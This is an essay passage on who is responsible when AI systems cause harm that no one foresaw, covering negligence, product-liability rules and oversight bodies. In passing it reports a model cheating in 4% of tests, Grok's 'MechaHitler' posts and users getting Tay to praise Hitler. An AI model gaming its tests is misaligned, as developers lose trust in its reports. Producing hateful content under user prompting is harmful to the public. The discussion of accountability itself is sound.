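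*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains why it seems unfair to blame manufacturers for what their machines learn to do. Manufacturers have traditionally been responsible for defects in their products, but they may be unable to predict behaviour that a machine has learned. If they aren't blamed, society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what the machines do. The paper applies this argument to crime. The law can't hold an AI agent responsible because it isn't a legal person, and its developer couldn't predict the act, so an agent might commit a crime for which nobody is responsible.

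Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who write on the ethics of computing, reply that people remain behind every AI system. People decided to build Grok, wrote its instructions and gave it an account that could post publicly. These were ordinary human decisions, however unpredictable the posts were. This reply doesn't show that any of those people could have foreseen the posts, so Johnson and Verdicchio still need to argue that they can be responsible even if they couldn't.

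One such argument is that people can often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. Suppose a brewery fills a million bottles a year and knows that about 1 in 10,000 will burst, but not which ones. If one injures a customer, the brewery can't excuse itself by saying that nobody could have predicted which bottle would burst, because it knew that some would and chose to sell beer in that glass. A developer whose model cheats in 4% of tests is in much the same position.

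xAI can't have expected the word "MechaHitler", but the general danger was well known. As NPR recounts, users had got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to praise Hitler within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016.

Responsibility is harder to judge for the first accident of its kind, when nobody had any reason to expect it, so it helps to ask what someone is supposed to be responsible for. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) reports that later writers divided Matthias's gap into four, which roughly concern who deserves blame (culpability), who owes an explanation to the people affected (moral accountability), who answers to the public (public accountability) and who must prevent the next accident (active responsibility). If a company couldn't have foreseen an accident, that is a good reason not to blame it. But it can still explain what happened, compensate people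 and change the system, and it is usually better placed to do so than anyone else.

Courts already handle cases of harm that nobody intended or expected. Under negligence law, an injured person can win damages by showing that someone failed to take reasonable care. This may be hard to show with AI, because the injured person would have to find a careless step in a training procedure that only the company can see. Even OpenAI took months to trace the cause of its own models' goblin problem.

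*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes that American courts borrow a rule from the law on defective products. If a model did something much like a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety that people could legitimately expect, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The company couldn't then have the case thrown out just because nobody could identify what had gone wrong in training.

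Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits could discourage developers from investigating the risks of their models and disclosing what they find, because future opponents could use those findings as evidence in court. Since the public depends heavily on developers to discover faults, lawsuits could make faults harder to detect and correct. He therefore thinks liability isn't enough, and that a government body or independent experts should check whether companies are investigating and reducing the risks before anyone is harmed.
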